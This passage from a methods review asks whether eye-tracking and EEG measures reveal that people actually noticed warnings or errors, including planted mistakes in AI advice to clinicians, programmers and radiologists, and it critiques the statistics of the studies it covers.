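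Of the 4,914 warnings shown to the whole group, participants never fixated 328. They fixated another 109 without recording them, which the researchers classified as looking but failing to see. They fixated a further 95 but recorded the wrong type. The researchers averaged each participant's eye measures within each category and compared the categories. The table shows the *p*-values, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

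| Measure | Not recorded vs correctly recorded | Not recorded vs misread | Misread vs correctly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations on the warning | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| Total fixation time on the warning | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.201 |
| Average saccade size | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Time to first look | 0.045 | 0.066 | 1.000 |
| Right-pupil size | 0.015 | 0.306 | 1.000 |

Saccade size distinguished warnings that participants fixated but failed to record from those they recorded correctly. Time to first look and right pupil size also did, but less clearly. Participants tended to make smaller saccades and look later when they failed to record a warning they had fixated. Total fixation time, which is effectively dwell, did not distinguish the two groups of warnings.

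### Differences that may come from the response

The measurement period for eye movements differed between categories. It ended when a participant recorded a warning and otherwise ran for the full ten seconds.

The screen layout could explain the result for saccades. Participants had to record warnings in a separate area of the screen, so they probably made at least one large saccade towards it each time. That saccade would raise the average for every warning they recorded, whether or not they had understood it. The results fit this explanation closely. Saccade size differed between warnings that participants responded to and those they didn't, but it did not differ reliably between misread and correctly recorded warnings, or between warnings they never fixated and those they fixated without recording.

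Finding a target can also change the next eye movement. In *Sequential effects in continued visual search*, people made their largest saccades just after fixating a target. Some of the difference in the air traffic task could therefore reflect processing. To test this, a researcher would have to measure saccades over the same short period after the first look at each warning, and stop before anyone moves towards the recording area.

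The time to the first look has a similar problem. A participant who first looks at a warning after nine seconds has one second left to record it, and may run out of time despite understanding it. Late looks will then be more common among unrecorded warnings even if participants process every warning they fixate.

The different periods also make the dwell result harder to interpret. If participants typically took five seconds to record a warning, equal dwell would mean that they spent twice as large a share of the period looking at the warnings they recorded. A comparison over equal periods might have found a difference in dwell.

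The pupil result is the least convincing. The left pupil showed no reliable difference between the categories, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect in the right pupil. Its results section suggests that correct detection was more demanding, while its discussion says that pupils were wider when participants failed to record a warning. *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, attributes the difference between the eyes to natural asymmetry and measurement noise. But noise large enough to hide an effect in the left eye may also have produced the effect in the right.

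A missing response is also weak evidence that someone failed to see a warning. Participants were told to report every warning, so they had little reason to ignore one deliberately, but they may have been counting aircraft or still recording the previous warning. Of the 189 warnings, 68 appeared immediately after another, and participants failed to record a fixated warning more often in these cases. Pausing the task after some unrecorded warnings and asking what the last one said would have separated people who missed the warning from people who were too busy to record it.

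### How well a classifier can do

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases. They used 421 warnings, split roughly equally among those that participants never fixated, fixated but did not record, misread, or recorded correctly. Using eye measures alone, the best classifiers were right 74% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, an earlier conference paper, reports the same accuracy and nearly the same counts, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

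Accuracy rose to 79% and average precision (positive predictive value) to 80% when the researchers also included whether each warning had come immediately after another as an input to the classifier. The often-quoted 80% therefore depends partly on information about the task, which an eye tracker doesn't provide.

One of the four categories, warnings that nobody fixated, is also trivial to identify because it is defined by the absence of fixations. Some of the classifiers identified it perfectly. If the best classifier did too, it was right about 72% of the time on the other three categories, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Much of that success could come from the large saccades towards the recording area.

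The best classifier found 77% of the warnings that participants fixated but did not record, and 85% of the warnings it flagged were such failures. But these failures made up about a quarter of the sample, compared with only about 2% of the fixated warnings in the experiment. If the classifier wrongly flagged misread and correctly recorded warnings at the same rate, it would flag about 410 warnings over the whole experiment, of which only about 84, or one in five, would be real failures.

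The researchers tested the classifiers by dividing the pooled warnings into five parts and holding out each part in turn. They don't mention keeping each person's warnings in the same part, so the classifiers may have learned individual participants' habits, such as one person's tendency to make small saccades and often fail to record warnings. The data and code are public, so another researcher could repeat the analysis, holding out one participant at a time.

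### A follow-up with trained participants

Li's thesis reports a second experiment that avoids some of these problems. The 38 participants either held air traffic control qualifications or had at least a year of experience in a realistic online simulation. For 40 minutes they guided 17 simulated aircraft towards landing. At unpredictable moments, the label of another aircraft turned red for five seconds, and participants had to press a key if they noticed. The eye data covered the same seven seconds for every alert.

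| | Pressed the key | Did not press the key |
|---|---|---|
| Fixated the alert | 291 | 21 |
| Did not fixate the alert | 57 | 52 |

Participants responded to 93% of the alerts they fixated, but also to 52% of those they did not. A label that turns red is easy to notice in peripheral vision, and the tracker may have missed some looks because it was only accurate to 0.5–1 degree.

When participants fixated an alert without responding, their fixations fell into fewer clusters than when they fixated and responded (*p* = 0.004). Their attention may have been narrower when they didn't respond. However, participants who noticed an alert could ask the pilot about it and check the surrounding traffic, which would spread their fixations over more of the screen. Equal seven-second recording periods don't remove this problem, because they include whatever participants did after responding.

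A classifier that used the position and rhythm of fixations was 93% accurate, compared with at most 84% for conventional eye measures. These figures are probably too high, because the test set seems to have included artificial examples, some of them probably blended from alerts in the training set. Only 21 alerts belonged to the "looked but failed to see" category, so the analysis added artificial examples by blending similar real ones until the four categories were equal in size. Most of the reported accuracies, including the 93%, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 233. That is about a fifth of 1,164, the total if each category had been expanded to 291, whereas a fifth of the 421 real alerts would be about 84.

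A later chapter of the thesis added artificial examples only to the training data. It attempted the harder task of predicting failures from eye movements in the five seconds before each alert. A random forest classifier identified none of the "looked but failed to see" cases in the test set, though there were only about four. It identified 31% when each alert contributed ten overlapping five-second periods. Neighbouring periods share four seconds of data, so this improvement is meaningful only if each alert's periods were all in the training data or all in the test data.

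### Eye movements before anything happens

Ficarella and colleagues measured eye movements only in the seconds before each change on an autopilot display. They wanted to separate two states that might make a later look less useful. One is disengagement, in which a person puts less effort into the task because nothing has required their attention for a while. The other is reduced vigilance, a loss of alertness over a long session.

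Participants watched four changing values for about 90 minutes and had to compare the direction of each of 152 changes with that of the previous change. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and the researchers assumed that longer waits would cause more disengagement. They used time since the start of the session to study vigilance.

After longer waits, participants made fewer saccades and fewer, longer fixations. As the session went on, they blinked more often, their blinks lasted longer, and their fixations became shorter. The effects of waiting were small. The published estimates imply about 10% fewer saccades after the longest wait than after the shortest, and responses about a quarter of a second slower. Blinks increased more, by roughly 60% from the first tenth of the session to the last.

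Eye movements predicted whether a participant's next response would be fast or slow with at best 56% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Slow responses were also not necessarily poor ones. Participants were right about 90% of the time, with no clear drop after longer waits, and their correct responses were about 0.2 seconds slower than their wrong ones. The study's eye-movement measures are a plausible sign of disengagement in a group, but they would be of little use for judging whether an operator was ready to check a particular diagnosis.

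### Brain responses to a single look

Researchers can also record the brain's response to each look with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response to one event is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of the event and average them. The average is called a fixation-related potential when the recordings are aligned to the start of a fixation. Some researchers instead align them to the saccade that brings the eyes to the object, which serves the same purpose.

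The P300 is the most useful part of the response for this question. It is a positive peak that appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after something draws a person's attention. When people search a display, the P300 is larger for fixations on the target than for fixations on other objects.

*EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search* (Brouwer, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Dias and others in which participants searched for a particular combination of coloured bars among similar combinations and had to report it as soon as they found it. Targets they reported produced a P300. For targets they fixated but did not report, the average EEG response was indistinguishable from the response to other objects. This is good evidence that the missed targets did not register as targets, and dwell time alone could not have provided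 it.

The misses were of a different kind in Brouwer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 21 participants looked at 15 locations in turn, for about a second each, and had to remember which two, three or four showed a system failure. In half the blocks they also did mental arithmetic with numbers they heard. They reported 96% of the failures without the arithmetic and 73% with it.

The brain response to missed failures resembled the response to reported ones, so participants had apparently recognised the missed failures and then forgotten them. EEG could not separate reported from missed failures, with 52% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Pupil size did slightly better, at 58%. Pupils were wider for missed failures, probably because the arithmetic was especially demanding at those moments. Participants also fixated missed failures for less time, mainly because they started looking at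 them late.

Together, the two experiments suggest that brain responses could help show whether an operator who fails a recall probe has forgotten the reading or never took it in. A P300 when they looked at the reading would be evidence that they had forgotten it. But the operator has to read a contradictory number and compare it with a diagnosis, which may take longer and vary in speed between people, so the average response could be weaker than for a symbol that always means failure.

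The method is also too imprecise to classify individual looks. Even without the arithmetic, Brouwer and colleagues could tell whether a participant was looking at a failure or a working system only 65% of the time. A study of verification would need to average many looks at contradictory readings, but each person can encounter only one planted error unprepared. Averaging first encounters across a large group would show whether operators typically noticed the contradictions, but not which operators did.

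### What a long look can mean

The AutoCAMS participants who caught the wrong diagnosis may have looked longer at each reading because they had already noticed the conflict. This possibility matters less if longer looks are used only as a sign of processing, because a person can't react to a conflict without taking in the information that reveals it.

But long looks have other causes. *Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes that people may fixate an object for a long time because they have trouble identifying it, and may recognise a target from a quick glance. In the air traffic experiment, misread warnings tended to get the most fixations and the longest looks, although the differences were not statistically reliable. Some participants may have looked longer because they were confused.

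Radiology traditionally sorts missed abnormalities by whether and how long the person looked at them. *Errors in visual search* explains that a target the person never fixated counts as a search error, one fixated briefly as a recognition error, and one fixated for a long time as a decision error. On this scheme, a long look at a missed target means that the person considered it and reached the wrong conclusion. The paper warns that the scheme depends on how visible the target is, since a fixation two degrees away may be close enough to identify a high-contrast letter but not a faint one.

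A long look can also mean that the person is thinking about something else. Ficarella and colleagues suggest that the longer fixations after long waits may reflect mind wandering, though they did not ask participants what they were thinking about. An operator whose mind wanders during a quiet hour could accumulate a lot of dwell time on the flow page.

Looking back at a reading is similarly ambiguous. An operator may look from the flow reading to the diagnosis and back because the two disagree, or because the operator has forgotten the flow value.

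Comparing looks at conflicting and agreeing readings can rule out some of these explanations. The comparison has to use the same values in both conditions, because people may look longer at any unusual number. Suppose the computer at the chemical plant can report either a leak, which would lower the flow, or a faulty temperature sensor, which would leave the flow normal. The same low flow reading would agree with the leak report and conflict with the sensor report.

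| | Computer reports a leak | Computer reports a faulty temperature sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Flow is normal | Conflict | Agreement |
| Flow is low | Agreement | Conflict |

Each flow value conflicts with one diagnosis and agrees with the other. If, for both values, participants look longer or return more often when there is a conflict, at least some of them must have related the reading to the diagnosis. Neither an unusual number nor general absent-mindedness would produce this pattern. Confusion could, but only if the conflict caused it, and then the person had still noticed that something didn't fit. To keep the conflict unexpected, the researcher can show each participant only one of the four combinations, once, after a series of correct recommendations.

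This would validate the extra looking as a sign of processing in a group. It could still miss a practised operator who sees the conflict at a glance and rejects the diagnosis immediately. It also could not show whether people were checking when the aid was right. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a careful operator will find no conflict in 95% of checks and so have no reason to look longer.

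## Comparisons made with AI decision aids

Several research groups have recorded the eye movements of doctors, programmers and other professionals as they checked advice from AI systems. Some of these groups also collected independent evidence of whether people caught the AI's mistakes. Few of them set out to validate gaze measures, so it takes some work to tell from their results whether looking at the evidence was associated with catching the error.

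### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor assessed a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, then chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses attributed to an AI, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had set these doses themselves, making them safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

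Thirty-eight doctors took part, but the eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19. These doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They did not fixate reliably more on the explanations, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked all 38 doctors whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

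Doctors usually rejected unsafe advice and looked at it more than at safe advice. However, they did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after unsafe advice appeared than after safe advice. They had just assessed the patient and committed to their own doses, so many could probably recognise a dangerous dose without checking these again.

Measuring dwell on raw data from when the recommendation appears would count such rejections as unverified. Measuring from when the doctor enters the room would include the assessment, but gaze data from that period can't show whether the doctor later compared the advice with their own findings.

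Neither paper compares the gaze of doctors who stopped unsafe advice with that of doctors who let it through. If the 19 doctors with gaze data let unsafe recommendations through at the overall rate, they would have let through only six or seven of their 38, which is too few for a useful comparison.

The nearest substitute is a measure of how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

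If a doctor first chose 200 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 400 and settled on 250, the recommendation's influence was 0.25. If more looking meant better checking, doctors who made more fixations should have been less influenced by unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence of a correlation between fixations and influence for either drug. But with 38 unsafe trials, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.44 or larger, even if each doctor's two trials are treated as independent.

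The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was also did not correlate with how often they fixated on it. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. It is equally a reason to be cautious about gaze, because a doctor may keep looking at an explanation that is hard to follow. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations with more text probably needed more looking than the graphical ones.

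They also cite an experiment by Cao and Huang in which people who spent a larger share of their gaze on an AI's recommendation were more likely to agree with it. In the intensive-care simulation, however, doctors looked more often at the advice they usually rejected. Evidently, people can look more at a recommendation whether they accept or reject it.

### Programmers and faulty code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 28 people, mostly students, as they repaired three Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, had produced the faulty parts from prompts the researchers chose because they led to errors. The programs had 12 bugs in total, and participants had 20 minutes per program. The researchers told half the participants that an AI had written the code.

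The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the others 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The informed group also fixated for longer, 254 seconds per program compared with 207. But the extra looking may not explain the extra repairs, because the informed group also used Copilot and code-search features more, though the evidence for those differences was weaker.

A more direct test compared each person's success with how they divided their gaze between the code and its comments, most of which were the prompts given to Copilot. The correlation was 0.103 (*p* = 0.066), which would explain about 1% of the variation in success. Getting this *p*-value from such a small correlation takes about 320 observations, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's attempts at the 12 bugs as independent. With 28 independent observations, *p* would be about 0.6. The direction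 of the correlation is also unclear, because the paper defines the ratio as time on code divided by time on comments but interprets a higher ratio as more attention to the prompts.

Repair is a demanding criterion, since a participant can notice a bug and fail to fix it in time. Participants ran the program and looked at the output about seven times per task, so they could also find bugs without reading the faulty line.

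Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a task closer to ordinary code review. They asked 32 software professionals to review four short Python files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but a label attributed some passages to an AI. The same passage had the label for some reviewers and not for others. Reviewers fixated on labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the most complex one, but the average length of their saccades did not change.

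In interviews, many reviewers said they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviewers spent more time on it without being more thorough. They base this on saccade length, treating short saccades as the sign of a detailed, line-by-line review. But a reviewer who reads a passage carefully twice will make saccades of about the same length as one who reads it once.

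The number of planted faults that reviewers found could have helped validate the gaze measures, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not score it and told participants that they would not assess performance. The reviewers did comment on each file, so someone could probably still work out which faults they caught. There is some reason to expect gaze to be related to fault detection, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and others in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs.

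### Medical images

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a nodule or mass. Boxes on the images marked what an AI had supposedly found. The researchers left out the correct box on 24 of the abnormal X-rays and put a false box on 12 of the normal ones. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

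The detection counts below follow from the published percentages. The gaze figures are medians for X-rays with a correct box.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Dwell on the nodule | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Share of the lungs covered by gaze | 85.5% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Nodules found when the AI missed them | 17 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
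| The same nodules, read without AI | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Normal X-rays judged correctly despite a false box | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| The same X-rays, read without AI | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Radiologist 2 looked least and was misled most by the AI. This fits the idea that less looking means less checking, but three people are too few to establish it. In the session without the boxes, Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, but found more nodules than either colleague, with more false alarms.

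Matsumoto and colleagues limited their main gaze analysis to X-rays with a correct box, so it does not show whether radiologists who looked longer at a false box were more likely to reject it. With correct boxes, radiologists looked at the nodule for an average of 1.3 seconds longer and were more accurate. However, everyone read the X-rays with boxes first, so some of the extra looking may have come from seeing the images for the first time. Matsumoto and colleagues also describe a mammography study by Gommers and others in which readers with AI support were more accurate and fixated lesions for longer, but looked at less of the breast. Both results are differences between reading with and without AI, so they do not show whether looking longer made a particular diagnosis more likely to be right.

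In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with an AI's diagnosis in view, then diagnosed the same images with explanations added. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, though seeing the images again may have contributed. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI. They could disagree with a correct diagnosis as well as a wrong one, so more fixations do not necessarily mean that they had caught an error.

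The clearest link between looking at the evidence and catching a fault comes from a task in which people had no AI recommendation to check. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), people judged whether videos were real, with average accuracies of 70.8% for one set and 62.0% for the other. Those who failed to recognise an AI-generated video looked more at areas away from the anomaly that revealed it. However, people may have kept looking at an anomaly because they had already noticed it.

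No published study appears to have compared the gaze of people who caught an AI's error with that of people who missed it, when both groups had fixated the evidence against the AI's recommendation. Medical imaging could supply many cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. For 12 of the mammograms, the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy on these 12 was between 20% and 46%, depending on experience, compared with about 80% when the suggestion was right. The radiologists therefore gave more than 170 wrong ratings on these 12 mammograms, and eye tracking could have shown how many came after a look at the relevant part of the image.

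### Images, programs and texts as raw data

At the chemical plant, one flow reading shows that there is no leak, but the information needed from an X-ray depends on the kind of mistake the AI made. A radiologist may need to look only at the rib to reject a box that the AI wrongly drew around it, but may have to search both lungs to find a nodule that the AI missed. Dwell time on the nodule therefore can't measure whether the search was complete. Gaze coverage is more suitable, but it depends on how much of the image the researcher assumes a person can perceive around each fixation.

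Checking a program often requires relating information from several places. One of Tang and colleagues' bugs was in code that created a lion for a zoo program. The code gave the lion feathers, which anyone who knows what a lion looks like can reject after reading that one line. It also set the wrong default conservation status. The correct status was in the instructions, so a participant who had not read them could only guess that the status in the code was wrong.

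With text, a claim can also be hard to check because the source doesn't mention it. Suppose an AI summary says that a contract allows cancellation with 30 days' notice. If the contract says 60 days, reading that clause is enough to find the error. If it says nothing about cancellation, the reader has to search the whole document to be sure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the output of language models can also be partly correct or subjective. If a summary calls the contract generous, for example, no particular passage would settle whether that is right.

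Long documents also give people more opportunity to read mindlessly. Tang et al. and Khojah et al. counted only fixations longer than 200 milliseconds. Khojah et al. take such fixations to show active processing, but a mindless reader can make them too.

A researcher can prevent people from relying on prior knowledge by changing the source and keeping the AI's output the same. All participants would receive the same summary, but half would receive a contract that specifies 30 days' notice and half a contract that specifies 60. Both terms are plausible, so participants can't tell from general knowledge whether the summary is right. Another group could judge the summary without the contract, as a baseline for guessing and distrust.

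This experiment would suit eye tracking because the position of the necessary clause is known. No published study appears to have recorded gaze while people checked AI-written text against a source document with a known contradiction, and tested whether looking at the contradictory passage predicted catching the error.

### Counting checks and inferring understanding

Researchers have more often counted what people open or consult. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, about two-thirds of participants opened every available evidence document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. Opening a document, like clicking in AutoCAMS, shows only that a participant was exposed to the information.

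Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between attempting to verify an answer and succeeding in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. All 18 studies in their review's table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine verification, and none of the outcomes listed is a gaze measure. Blanchard et al. also warn that researchers often infer the steps before a decision from the decision itself.

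Sometimes no criterion is available. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work, and four opened data or results in a separate image viewer. An eye tracker that covered only the agent's window would have missed those checks. The biologists judged the results partly from their knowledge of the tissue, and the researchers had no independent reference to show whether those judgements were right. The researchers therefore use "verification" for activities intended to assess a result, whether or not these establish that it is correct.

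Other researchers infer a person's state of mind from gaze and test the inference against that person's opinion. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) predicted with 66% accuracy how confident people were in choosing between two AI-generated images. Their gaze switched between the images more often when they were unsure. The study tested gaze against people's confidence in their own preferences, so the result doesn't show whether gaze could identify a correct judgement.

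In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that infers from a reader's gaze which parts of a text were difficult, then discusses those parts with the reader. Thirty-six people used both this assistant and a version without gaze data. They rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate and recalled more of the text after using the gaze-based assistant.

The recall questions came after the discussion, so they measure what people knew once the assistant had helped them. They can't show whether the assistant had correctly identified what a reader had failed to understand. To test this, the researchers would have to ask about each passage before giving any help and see whether readers did worse on the passages the assistant had picked out.
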